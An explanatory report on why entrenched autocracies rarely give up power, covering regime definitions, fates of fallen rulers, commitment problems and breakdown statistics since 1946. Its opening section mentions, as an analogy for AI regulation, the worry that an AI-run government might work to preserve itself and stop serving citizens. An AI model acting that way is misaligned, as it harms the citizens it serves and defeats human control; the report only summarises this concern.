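# Why entrenched autocracies rarely give up power voluntarily, and what that implies for regulating AI

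## The claim and the terms it depends on

An autocracy is a country whose rulers hold power without fair, competitive elections. A familiar claim is that such rulers, whether kings, generals, ruling parties or lone dictators, rarely give up power voluntarily. The strong form of this claim, that autocrats never leave unless somebody forces them out, would be refuted by one ruler who stepped down freely. The weak form is that they seldom choose to leave. Working out how often they do requires first deciding who is leaving, what they are leaving, and how much pressure a choice can be under and still be a choice.

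Some people who worry about artificial intelligence use the claim as an analogy. They expect AI to become so useful to economies and states that nobody will be able to withdraw it, so they conclude that governments should set limits early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a dependence that deepens with each gain in efficiency, until AI resembles a power grid, which a country cannot shut off without immense harm. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of AI, compares AI to banks that regulators have the legal power to close but do not dare to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a separate worry about the state itself, that a government run largely by AI might work to preserve itself and stop serving its citizens. Arguments about dependence can stand without any reference to dictators, but the comparison with autocracies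 adds the political idea that whoever holds power, or profits from it, will not hand it back when asked.

### Leaders, regimes and spells

In 1981 Islamist extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, hoping to end the secular regime he led. Hosni Mubarak, a fellow officer and ruling-party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly took his place, and the same group went on governing by the same basic rules. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *New Data Set*, a catalogue of autocracies between 1946 and 2010, use the case to distinguish the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime. They define an autocratic regime as the set of formal and informal rules that determine which group governs without fair elections. This small group consists of the people who make the most important decisions, and the leader needs their support to stay in office. The definition includes informal rules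 because many autocracies keep democratic institutions for show but make the real decisions by other rules.

A third unit is the autocratic spell, an unbroken run of years without democracy, regardless of who governs. Geddes and colleagues count Iran as having been in one spell since 1925, with two regimes within it. The first was a monarchy, ruled by Reza Shah Pahlavi and then by his son, Mohammad Reza Shah, who decided policy with a few advisers he chose himself. The revolution of 1979 replaced the monarchy with a theocracy under a clerical Supreme Leader. The new rulers arrested most of the Shah's powerful officials who were still in the country, and clergy and Revolutionary Guard commanders took over the important positions. The rules about who could rise to the top changed completely, but the country remained an autocracy throughout.

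Even this example depends on a judgment. Some observers regard Mohammad Mossadegh's government in the early 1950s as democratic, which would split the spell in two. Geddes and colleagues disagree, arguing that the Shah could still choose governments and open or close the political system as he liked.

Iran's Islamic Republic has also changed leaders. Ruhollah Khomeini was its first Supreme Leader and Ali Khamenei its second, until a US-Israeli airstrike killed Khamenei at the end of February 2026. His son Mojtaba took the post a week later, as Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*. The killing appears to have left the regime in place, as Sadat's did when Mubarak succeeded him. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reports that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures has led decision-making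 since the strike, and that it is unclear how much power Mojtaba Khamenei has. Collective rule by existing insiders would still be the old regime. If the commanders had taken the choice of leader away from the clergy, there would be a case for calling it a new one.

In a similar case, a US raid removed Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The political scientist José Kaire thinks Maduro's removal may let regime insiders gain independence and influence, though he says it is too early to be sure (Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*). His expectation assumes that those insiders are still in place.

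Whether an autocracy counts as giving up power voluntarily can depend on whether the claim is about leaders or ruling groups, even before anyone considers motives. In Mexico in the 1940s, President Manuel Ávila Camacho, a general, handed the presidency to Miguel Alemán, a civilian lawyer he had picked himself. There was no coup or uprising, and the ruling party kept all its power. If the strong claim is about individual leaders, handovers like this are enough to refute it, but they are irrelevant to whether ruling groups surrender control. Spain is the reverse case. Francisco Franco held power until he died, and the men he left behind then dismantled his regime.

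Confusing the units has misled good researchers. Adam Przeworski and his coauthors concluded in *Democracy and Development* that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. But their data recorded spells of dictatorship, which end only when democracy arrives. Geddes and colleagues point out that the finding therefore shows only that crises do not raise the odds of democratization. If a crisis brought down one dictatorship and another replaced it, the data would not have recorded the change.

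### What can follow a leader's fall

Three things can happen when an autocratic leader loses power. The regime may continue under a new leader, as Egypt's did in 1981. A new autocracy may replace it, as in Iran in 1979. Or the country may move to democracy, as Tunisia did in 2011, when Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled after weeks of protest and members of the elite that had supported him cooperated in a transition.

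Regime breakdown means a ruling group's loss of control, whether a democracy or a new autocracy comes next. Democratization covers only a change from autocracy to government chosen in competitive elections. Data sets differ in how competitive the elections must be and how many people must have the vote.

Geddes and colleagues record a breakdown in any of three circumstances:

- The incumbent side loses a competitive election and lets the winner take office.
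- A coup, uprising, insurgency, invasion or other use of force ousts the government, and a different regime replaces it.
- The ruling group itself changes the basic rules so much that leaders, or the people who decide major policies, now come from a different group.

Most cases are easy to classify, but coups by one officer against another are harder. If the new leader comes from the same inner circle as the old one, only the leader has changed. If he brings a different group to power, such as officers of another ethnic group in a country where ethnicity dominates politics, the regime has changed too. Polity, a widely used index of how democratic institutions are, can miss a change of regime. When General Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's civilian president, Milton Obote, in 1971, the ruling group's ethnic make-up and institutional base changed drastically. But the two men were about equally free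 of restraint, so Uganda's Polity score stayed much the same, and a researcher relying on it would see one continuous regime.

### Party, army or one man

Autocracies also differ in who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a dominant-party regime, the ruling party controls them and can sometimes restrain the leader. In a military regime, as Geddes and colleagues define it, the officer corps rules as a body, and other officers constrain the one who governs. In a personalist regime, one person has discretion over policy and appointments, and no party or army is strong enough to stop him. The rest are monarchies, hybrids and a few rarer forms.

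A regime led by a military officer can still be personalist. Amin was a general, but he shut most of the army out of decisions, so his regime counts as personalist. To tell personalist regimes from military ones, coders collect facts such as who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed. Another well-known data set, by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland, classifies an autocracy as military if its leader has ever been an officer. That rule is easier to apply consistently, but it puts Amin's regime in the same class as a junta whose members can overrule one another.

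Regimes can also change type. Huntington (1991), in *How Countries Democratize*, places Chile under Augusto Pinochet among the personal dictatorships. It began as a military regime, but Pinochet stayed so long, and so dominated the heads of the services, that it in effect became his own. The distinction matters to the claim because a generalization about "autocrats" combines military rulers with rulers who had nowhere to go outside government. Huntington observes that military rulers almost never presented themselves as permanent, and that they had a profession to return to.

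### Four ways of leaving

The word "voluntarily" covers at least two quite different situations. A ruler may leave unthreatened, when he could have stayed on without intolerable consequences, or he may concede under threat because he judges that resisting would end worse. People often stretch the word to cover a third situation, in which a ruler means to stay but loses power through his own error. It does not cover rulers removed by opponents, colleagues or foreign troops.

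Clear examples of unthreatened reform are hard to find. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020), a study of how democracies have begun since 1800, includes Britain's Third Reform Act of 1884, which gave rural householders the vote. Historians have called William Gladstone's bill a cold calculation, and one of his colleagues expected it to win the Liberals the next elections. On this reading, the party chose reform, though it hoped to stay in office as a result. But rural demonstrations had frightened some members of parliament beforehand, so the law could also be classed as a concession.

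Concessions made under threat are easier to identify. In Belgium in 1848, a Liberal government alarmed by food riots and socialist agitation extended the vote to the lower and middle bourgeoisie to split them from the radicals. Frederick VII of Denmark accepted a constitutional monarchy the same year. Treisman says that Frederick consciously chose reform, which is true, but he did so in the year that revolution drove Louis-Philippe of France from his throne.

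Rulers who lose power through their own error never intended to leave. Pinochet held a plebiscite he was certain he would win. Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's junta, invaded the Falkland Islands believing Britain would not fight, and lost his position after the defeat. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reinvigorate the Communist Party, but his reforms set off conflicts he could not manage. Treisman counts such a step as a mistake only if another feasible course would have served the ruler better, so he excludes reasonable gambles that went wrong.

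Removal overlaps with error, because a ruler can be removed by force as a result of his own mistake. Louis-Philippe's minister Adolphe Thiers begged him to add fifty or a hundred thousand voters to the rolls. The king refused, and a revolution overthrew him. Geddes and colleagues' division of breakdowns into coerced and non-coerced likewise doesn't separate them by cause. Their non-coerced group includes lost elections and rule changes by insiders, so it covers rulers who gave way out of fear and rulers who misjudged the voters, as well as any who were content to go.

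The share of transitions that count as voluntary depends heavily on how they are classified. Huntington lists 35 countries that democratized, or at least liberalized significantly, between 1974 and 1990. In 16 of them, which he calls transformations, the people in power led the change. In 11, the change came largely from joint action by government and opposition. In six, the opposition led and the regime collapsed or fell to its opponents, and in two, a foreign power intervened. Counting only the transformations as voluntary gives 16 out of 35, a little under half. Adding the 11 joint cases, on the view that a government which negotiates its exit has chosen it, brings the total to 27, more than three-quarters.

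The figure could also be lower. Huntington's 16 transformations include Spain, Chile, Turkey, Bulgaria, Taiwan and the Soviet Union, and Treisman uses all six to illustrate mistakes by rulers or their colleagues. Without them, at most ten voluntary exits remain, less than 30% of all cases. Some of those ten would also drop out if exits made under pressure didn't count as voluntary, because Huntington says that military rulers who took the lead sometimes did so in response to popular and opposition pressure.

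Huntington and Treisman largely agree that King Juan Carlos and his prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, took Spain to democracy from inside the government. Huntington focuses on the men in office at the time, whom he considers reformers. Treisman thinks the transition resulted from a mistake by Franco, who had chosen Juan Carlos as his heir to preserve the system.

Losing power through error seems involuntary, since the ruler was trying to stay. Concession under threat is harder to classify. If every strike, debt or hostile vote counts as force, the strong claim becomes almost impossible to refute and much less informative. It is better to treat concessions as a separate category and report how many there are. With concessions separated, Treisman's conclusion that rulers in most democratizations did not mean to cede power supports the weak claim, but only for the cases he studied. Neither his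 list nor Huntington's includes autocrats who were still in power or who lost it to another autocracy, so neither can show how often rulers who hold power decide to give it up.

In this report, an "entrenched" regime is one whose failure rate (the chance that it will end in the coming year) has fallen because of something it has built over time, such as a party organization or a loyal police force. Age alone is weaker evidence of entrenchment. Treisman notes that more competent rulers survive longer, and if the same holds for regimes, a group of old ones would have a low failure rate even if none had grown stronger since its founding.

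## Why rulers hold on, and what happens to those who leave

An autocrat considering leaving office has to think about both what he would give up and what his successors might do to him. Political scientists have modeled how rulers keep their supporters and why ruling groups sometimes share power, and have traced what happened to rulers after they lost power. A recurring problem in this work is that once power changes hands, there may be nobody able to make the winner keep the promises he made while bargaining for it.

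### Paying for loyalty

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out his orders. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors build on this point in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), which Geddes and colleagues summarize and criticize. The book's theory covers both democracies and autocracies and depends on the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

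Rulers who need only a few supporters tend to spend money on private rewards for them, at the expense of everyone else. Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend on keeping power. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them $1 million in cash, contracts or well-paid posts. If he needs ten million supporters, he can give each of them only $10, so he will do better to spend the money on roads and schools they can all use.

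The larger the selectorate, the more easily a ruler can replace a supporter. An insider who helps a challenger into office may not be kept on afterwards. If the new ruler needs 100 people and picks them at random, the defector has an even chance of a place in a pool of 200 but only a one in a thousand chance in a pool of 100,000. Because an insider in the larger pool is more likely to lose his place by defecting, the current ruler can pay him less and still keep his loyalty. By this reasoning, a dominant-party regime with many members and few real decision-makers suits its leader better than a monarchy does, because a king has fewer people to choose from.

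Insiders who live on private rewards have good reason to oppose democracy, because it would leave them with only the public goods that everyone shares, such as roads. But Geddes and colleagues point out that the original theory cannot explain regime change, because it treats the size of both groups as fixed. A later version by Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith allows regimes to change, but only under certain conditions. Group size also doesn't distinguish a junta from a personalist regime, since the leaders of both may depend on equally few people.

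### Sharing power with dangerous allies

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik gives more attention to the threat from a ruler's own allies. He argues that an autocrat must control the people he excludes from power and share power with the insiders who helped him get it. No independent court can enforce an agreement with either group, and each side knows the other may turn to violence.

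Power-sharing usually begins with a bargain. The ruler's allies put him in office, and he promises them ministries, commands and a say in decisions. He then has an incentive to take more than his share, for instance by moving his own men into regiments that an ally controls. The allies' main way to punish him is a coup, but a coup may fail, and they often can't tell whether a transfer or an arrest is routine or part of a grab for power. So they let small moves pass, and each one makes the ruler a little stronger and a later coup less likely to work. Unless the allies act in time, he becomes so strong that they can no longer threaten him. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat.

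Regular meetings of a party committee or ruling council can make the bargain more stable because they let allies see what the ruler is doing. Allies then don't have to rebel on suspicion, and a ruler who keeps to the bargain has less to fear from them.

A ruler who expects mass unrest may need soldiers to suppress it, and he has to give them weapons, money and some independence. They can then use these to demand concessions or remove him. If he keeps the army weak to prevent this, he has less protection against the public.

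Svolik's argument helps explain why the strongest dictators may find it hardest to leave office. A ruler secures himself by breaking any party or army faction that could act against him, but those same groups could have protected him in retirement.

### The vote as a promise that rulers cannot take back

Some ruling groups have nevertheless shared power with the people they excluded. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that rich elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them because the elites feared revolution and had no other believable way to secure peace. These elites faced a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because nobody can hold one side to its promise once power has shifted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining its economics prize for Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson, gives the same problem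 as one reason inefficient institutions often persist.

In the model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In some years the poor could overthrow the government and take over the economy's assets, although the upheaval would destroy some of those assets. In other years a revolution would not be worth attempting. At the start of each year, both sides learn which kind of year it is. The rich then either extend the vote or keep power and set a tax, whose proceeds are shared equally among everyone. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt.

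A frightened elite would rather pay the poor off and keep power. But it will have no reason to go on paying when the danger passes, and the poor know this. Suppose a poor household has an income of 1 a year without transfers and 2 with the largest transfers the economy can support. (Above a certain tax rate, people would move their work into activities that the state can't tax.) Households count each year as worth 90% of the year before, and q is the chance that revolution is possible in any given year. If the elite pays only when it feels threatened, a household that accepts the offer in a dangerous year can expect a weighted average of

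2 − 0.9 × (1 − q)

a year. The part subtracted is the cost of the quiet years ahead, when the transfers will stop.

Suppose a successful revolution would be worth 1.5 a year to the same household. If revolution is possible in only one year in twenty, the elite's promise is worth about 1.15, and the poor will revolt unless they get something better. So the elite gives them the vote. Most voters are then poor and can set the tax every year, so each poor household gets 2 every year. The poor have no reason to revolt, and the elite pays more tax but avoids losing everything.

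Surprisingly, a well-organized opposition that poses a constant threat makes an extension of the vote less likely. If revolution is possible in three years out of five, the elite's promise is worth 1.64, which is more than a revolution would bring. The elite can then keep its monopoly of power by paying whenever the threat returns. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

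In the example, transfers are enough to prevent a revolution whenever q is above about 0.44. The exact threshold deserves less weight than the reasoning behind it, because Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the proposition that describes what happens on either side of it, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

The argument depends on the assumption that the elite cannot withdraw the vote. If the elite could cancel voting rights as easily as a subsidy, extending them would reassure nobody. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that coups happen, but argue that people become harder to exclude from politics once they can vote and have formed parties.

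Acemoglu and Robinson use Britain as evidence, which widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Income inequality in England and Wales, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality, and 1 means one person has all the income), rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, although the First World War would have raised them anyway. The timing fits the model, but it also fits other explanations, such as changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson think all of these probably contributed, but that fear of revolution was the main reason the poor were given the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Treisman found that unrest was common before democratizations but that few cases fit the rest of the model.

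### Why a promise of immunity is hard to believe

Britain's elite gave up some of its income and influence, but its members could expect to keep their homes and freedom. A dictator who has jailed or killed his opponents risks more. The commitment problem is now reversed, because the opposition has to convince him that it will leave him alone once it controls the police and the courts. It has good reason to offer him immunity before he resigns, but afterwards it may gain support by putting him on trial, and he can no longer stop it.

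Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, describes a "punishment dilemma" in which a peaceful change could leave both the regime's supporters and its opponents better off, but a ruler who expects punishment won't agree to a deal because no court would enforce it. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, add that democracy may bring to power people who took no part in the deal, so even sincere negotiators can't guarantee that it will be kept.

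Asylum puts a ruler out of his opponents' reach, but he then depends on his host's promise to protect him. Sutter notes that the host may have an incentive to break it. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned during a civil war in 2003 and took asylum in Nigeria. Nigeria gave him up in 2006 under pressure from the United States and others, and a UN-backed court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

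Military rulers are better protected, because the army keeps its weapons after it hands the government to civilians and can threaten to come back if the civilians break the agreement. Leaders of a strong ruling party have some protection too, because the party may survive the transition and win office again.

Rulers can also try to protect themselves by law. Albertus and Menaldo studied 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004 and recorded whether the last leader before each one suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving. In 54 cases the new democracy kept a constitution written under autocracy, and five of those 54 leaders (9%) suffered one of these punishments. In the other 59 cases, 14 leaders did (24%).

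The difference may overstate what a constitution can do. A ruler strong enough to impose one on his successors might have been strong enough to avoid punishment without it. Albertus and Menaldo tried to isolate the constitution's effect by using state capacity and legislative strength before the transition, both of which help an outgoing regime impose a constitution. They still found a link with lighter punishment. But this method works only if a capable state and a strong legislature don't protect former rulers in other ways, which they might.

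### What happened to rulers who fell

Geddes and colleagues used Archigos, a database of political leaders, to compare how often autocrats in different types of regime went into exile, went to prison or died violently immediately after losing office. One of these happened to 69% of personalist leaders and 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Monarchs and military rulers fell in between.

In every type of regime except military ones, punishment was more common when the regime fell along with its leader. A fallen leader's former allies usually decide what happens to him if the regime survives, while his enemies do if it collapses. Monarchs' risk of punishment was nearly half as large when the monarchy outlasted them, but this figure is uncertain because so few monarchs have lost their thrones while alive.

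Leaders who fell with their regimes were more likely to escape exile, prison and death if democracy followed than if a new autocracy did. Under democracy, 80% of party leaders escaped all three, compared with 36% under a new autocracy. The shares were 63% and 37% for military leaders, and 36% and 16% for personalist leaders. Geddes and colleagues suggest that a new dictator is more likely than a democratic government to use force against a predecessor who could threaten him. They think personalist leaders remain at risk even under democracy because these leaders leave behind no strong party or professional army that could protect them or enforce a promise of immunity.

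These figures count exile as a punishment, but for some rulers it was a comfortable retirement. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, notes that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin to a villa in Saudi Arabia. So the 69% includes some personalist leaders who took the best exit available. The figures can also make leaving look safer than it was, because they cover only the immediate aftermath. Police arrested Pinochet in London eight years after he gave up Chile's presidency in 1990.

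### When leaving becomes the better bet

A rough calculation shows how these odds might affect a ruler's decision. Suppose he values keeping power at 1, leaving safely at 0.5 and being punished at 0. Suppose also that democracy follows if he negotiates, but that if he holds on, he keeps power with probability p and otherwise loses it to a new autocracy.

Suppose staying in power is worth 1 to a party leader and a safe fate after losing it is worth 0.5. If he negotiates, he has an 80% chance of a safe fate, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If he holds on, he survives in power with probability p. If he fails, he has a 36% chance of a safe fate, which is worth 0.18, so holding on is worth p + 0.18 × (1 − p) overall. This is less than 0.40 when p is below about 27%, so he should negotiate once his chance of survival falls below that level.

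For a personalist leader, negotiating is worth 0.18 and holding on is worth p + 0.08 × (1 − p), where p is his chance of survival. Holding on is the better choice unless p is below about 11%. The table applies the same calculation to military leaders and to different values for a safe exit.

| Type of leader | Safe fate if a new autocracy follows | Safe fate if democracy follows | Threshold if a safe exit is worth 0.2 | Threshold if it is worth 0.5 | Threshold if it is worth 0.8 |
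|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 36% | 80% | 9% | 27% | 49% |
| Military | 37% | 63% | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| Personalist | 16% | 36% | 4% | 11% | 18% |

The thresholds depend heavily on how appealing a ruler finds retirement, but personalist leaders hold on longest at all three levels of appeal, because negotiating improves their prospects so little.

The assumption about what follows a failed stand matters even more. On these numbers, a ruler who expects democracy whether he negotiates or loses should never negotiate, because he would be equally safe either way and might win if he fought. But a new democracy may well treat a ruler who fought to the end more harshly than one who stepped aside. The percentages can't show this, because they combine leaders who negotiated with leaders who were forced out. Rulers who negotiated may also have had the least to fear, so the averages may be a poor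 guide to what would happen to a more brutal ruler who negotiated.

If a foreign government could reliably guarantee a personalist leader safe exile, and he valued that at 0.5, his threshold would rise from 11% to about 46%. Geddes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without calculating a threshold. They think that cutting aid might be enough to push a military or dominant-party regime toward democracy, but that a personalist dictator would probably also need an offer of safe exile. They also cite studies in which dictators who feared punishment were more likely to start wars, so leaving a ruler without a safe way out may harm neighboring countries too.

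Timing is another problem, because a real ruler can put the decision off. His opponents may be eager to bargain while he still has a good chance of surviving, but may see no need to offer him anything once that chance has fallen to 11%. He may also misjudge his chances and pass his threshold without noticing.

### Whether the threat of prosecution makes rulers cling on

Safe exile has become harder to guarantee since 1998. That year, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and Britain became the first country to arrest a foreign former leader, Pinochet, for international human rights crimes. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Krcmaric (2018) tested whether other rulers responded to these changes. He used yearly data on leaders from 1960 to 2010 to compare "culpable" leaders with the rest, before and after 1998. He counted leaders as culpable once state forces had deliberately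 killed at least 1,000 civilians during their rule.

Before 1998, culpable and other leaders went into exile at nearly the same rate. Since then, culpable leaders have been about six times less likely than other leaders to do so. This comparison is more convincing than a simple fall in the number of exiles, since a general change in world politics would have affected other leaders too. Krcmaric also found no gap between the two groups from 1989 to 1997, so the end of the Cold War alone doesn't explain the later difference. But exile is rare in any one year, so a few more departures could have changed the ratio considerably.

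Krcmaric contrasts Marcos, Duvalier and Amin with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire and Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who tried to stay in power despite the danger. Gaddafi died at the hands of rebels in 2011. Assad held on through 13 years of war and then fled to Moscow in December 2024. His escape suggests that exile is still possible for a culpable ruler if his host is strong enough to resist foreign pressure, which Nigeria was not when it hosted Taylor.

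A ruler who sees officials on trial in a neighboring country may expect the same treatment after a transition at home. In *Do Human Rights Prosecutions Deter Dictators From Leaving Power?* (2011), Escriba-Folch and Wright predicted that this would matter most to personalist dictators, who have the fewest guarantees after leaving office. Their full study, *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015), found that personalist regimes were indeed less likely to democratize when their neighbors prosecuted human rights abusers, while other autocracies were not deterred. The 2011 paper found no link between neighbors' trials and the replacement of one dictatorship by another, which fits their explanation because former dictators usually face courts only after a country becomes democratic.

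Defenders of prosecution reply that trials prevent abuses. Sikkink and Kim (2009), in *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions*, studied countries that had gone through a transition and found less repression where governments had put abusers on trial. Escriba-Folch and Wright accept this finding and think it is compatible with their own. The countries Sikkink and Kim studied had already changed regime, so the results can't show whether trials discourage dictators elsewhere from leaving. Prosecution could reduce repression in new democracies and also prolong the rule of personalist dictators in neighboring countries.

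Krcmaric (2015), in *The Justice Dilemma*, found signs of both effects. Since 1998, civil wars have lasted longer when a culpable leader was in power, which was not true before. But leaders have also been about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities, which he attributes to their wish to keep exile available. His evidence for this benefit is weaker than his evidence on exile, because it compares two periods and much else changed between them.

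A ruler may also accept the risk of prosecution on purpose. James Hollyer argues on the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2011) that an autocrat who signs a human rights treaty makes losing office more dangerous for himself, and so shows his opponents how hard he will fight to keep it. Some of them may then give up. If Hollyer is right, some rulers exposed to prosecution were already among the most determined to stay, and researchers could mistake their determination for an effect of the law.

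*Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) describes the evidence on trials, amnesties and similar measures in new democracies as mixed. Part of the difficulty is that it is best to threaten punishment before a ruler commits atrocities, but to offer amnesty afterwards, when he is deciding whether to leave. Governments that regularly offer amnesty will weaken their threats, because other rulers will expect the same terms.

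## How and when autocratic regimes have ended since 1946

Fear of punishment gives rulers a reason to stay in power, but many regimes have ended anyway. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010 in independent countries of more than a million people. In 2010, 54 were still in power, so about 226 had ended.

More than half of the autocratic regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

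### When a regime begins and ends

These counts depend on rules for dating regimes. In the data set, an autocratic regime begins when one of three things happens:

- A leader takes power without winning a reasonably fair, competitive election or lawfully succeeding somebody who did.
- An elected government limits competition at later elections, for example by arresting opposition politicians.
- The army allows a competitive election but bans a party that many people would vote for, or dictates policy in important areas.

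A regime's end date is the day of the event that ended it, such as a lost election, the leader's flight, insurgents' capture of the capital, or insiders changing the rules about who can rule. Years under foreign occupation, without a central government, or under a caretaker government preparing for democracy count as neither autocratic nor democratic.

Under their rules, Geddes and colleagues count three regimes in Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, even though serving or former officers governed throughout. General René Barrientos seized power in 1964 with a populist faction of the army and brought civilian groups into government. After he died in 1969, General Alfredo Ovando replaced that alliance with a junta of top commanders. In 1971 Hugo Banzer, an exiled former colonel, took power with help from a right-wing faction of the army and two political parties, and built a regime under his personal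 control.

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) divide history more finely. Their paper, *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, catalogues more than 1,900 regimes, democratic and autocratic, in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime in much the same way as Geddes and colleagues but count smaller changes in the rules. For example, they treat the extension of the vote from men to women as a change of regime, whereas Geddes and colleagues accept an election as democratic if a tenth of the population could vote. For the years and countries that both data sets cover, Djuve and colleagues have 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues have 487 (280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic periods).

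Iran accounts for some of the difference. Djuve and colleagues split the Pahlavi monarchy into three regimes, divided by the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. They also count the eleven weeks between the Shah's flight and the declaration of the Islamic Republic as a separate regime. Under their rules, the average regime lasts only about half as long, so any statement about how long autocracies last needs a definition of what counts as an ending.

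The choice of rules seems to matter less for which regimes break down. Djuve and colleagues ran the same statistical model on both data sets for 1946 to 2013 and got similar results. Breakdown was more common in poor countries, after slow or negative growth, and under regimes that mixed democratic and autocratic features. In both data sets, the estimated risk was highest about a third of the way up a scale from no electoral democracy to full electoral democracy. One explanation is that a mixed regime can't repress its opponents as thoroughly as a harsh dictatorship, but also doesn't give them the fair chance of winning office that they would have in a democracy.

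### How long regimes lasted

In Geddes and colleagues' data, the median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, so a typical regime outlived its first ruler. Unbroken spells of autocracy lasted longer, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on the data set, because many countries went straight from one autocracy to the next.

Military and personalist regimes were much shorter-lived than the rest, with a median of only eight years. Dominant-party regimes and monarchies typically lasted about as long as a whole autocratic spell. (Here and in the other comparisons by type, Geddes and colleagues group most hybrid regimes with the main type they resemble. Regimes that were part military and part personalist count as military, and so do those in which officers controlled policy behind an elected government.)

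Yearly failure rates varied even more, from about 2% for monarchies to 13% for military regimes. If those rates stayed constant, half of military regimes would fall within five years and half of monarchies within 34. The rate for monarchies is based on few cases, since only 12 fell during the period and seven were still in power at its end.

Individual military rulers were even less secure than their regimes, because a junta could replace its president and go on governing. They lost office at a rate of 16% to 20% a year. In personalist regimes, the rates for leaders and regimes were similar. The regime usually fell with its ruler, though a few survived a change of leader, as Haiti's did when Jean-Claude Duvalier succeeded his father.

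About 226 autocratic regimes of all types ended over 4,587 country-years, or roughly 5% a year. That low annual rate fits the common impression that autocracies hardly ever give up power, but half of the regimes lasted no more than 14 years.

That average also combines very different periods. Dominant-party regimes were the most common type for most of the years after 1946, but their number fell by about half at the end of the Cold War. Military regimes were most numerous at the height of the Cold War and have declined since the 1980s. Personalist regimes became steadily more common, and by 2010 they rivalled dominant-party ones in number. Geddes and colleagues attribute much of the rise and fall of party and military regimes to the United States and the Soviet Union, which propped up friendly dictatorships while competing with each other.

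### Force, elections and rule changes

Force ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell, more than 60% of the dominant-party ones, and most of the monarchies. Only military regimes ended more often through an election or a rule change than by force. This fits the evidence on leaders' fates, since officers who give up power can usually expect better treatment than personalist rulers can.

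Fewer than one in five coerced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of uncoerced ones. If a little under half of all breakdowns led to democracy, then at these rates roughly half of all breakdowns were coerced. At most, the other half were voluntary exits, but the true share is probably far lower because uncoerced breakdowns also include concessions and miscalculations.

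Geddes and colleagues grouped regime breakdowns by death toll, into those with no deaths, up to 25, up to 1,000 and more than 1,000. Most breakdowns were non-violent, and these were more likely than violent ones to lead to democracy.

These figures could appear even if a peaceful exit did not make democracy more likely. Suppose 100 regimes govern countries with established parties and a professional army, and another 100 govern countries with neither. In the first group, 90 regimes leave peacefully, and 80% are followed by democracy however they leave. In the second, ten leave peacefully, and 10% are followed by democracy however they leave. Democracy would then follow 73% of all peaceful exits and 17% of the others, because most peaceful exits would occur in countries with established parties and a professional army.

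In this example, 73 of the 100 peaceful exits lead to democracy (72 in the first group and one in the second), compared with 17 of the 100 forced exits (eight in the first group and nine in the second). These percentages are close to the real ones, even though persuading a ruler in the example to leave peacefully would not change his country's prospects. Geddes and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which do not control for features of the society or the regime that could affect both how a regime falls and what replaces it.

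Regime type is one such feature. Military regimes were the least likely to need forcing out, and the only type that more often gave way to democracy than to another autocracy. Personalist regimes were the least likely to democratize. Geddes and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The conditions that let one man take control may also be bad for democracy. His rule may weaken the parties, courts and civic groups that a democracy needs. Or he may refuse to negotiate, which makes his opponents more likely to turn to force, as they did in Libya and Yemen in 2011.

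But regime type can't account for the whole gap. Force ended about two-thirds of the personalist regimes that became democracies, but 80% or more of all personalist regimes that fell. Suppose 100 personalist regimes fall, 80 of them by force, and 30 become democracies, 20 of them after a forced exit. Democracy then follows a quarter of the 80 forced exits and half of the 20 unforced ones. The number 30 is invented, but any other number would give the same two-to-one ratio, and the ratio would be higher if force ended more than 80 of the regimes. So even among personalist regimes, unforced exits were at least about twice as likely as forced ones to lead to democracy. Differences among these regimes, such as how much of a party the ruler had left intact, could still be the cause.

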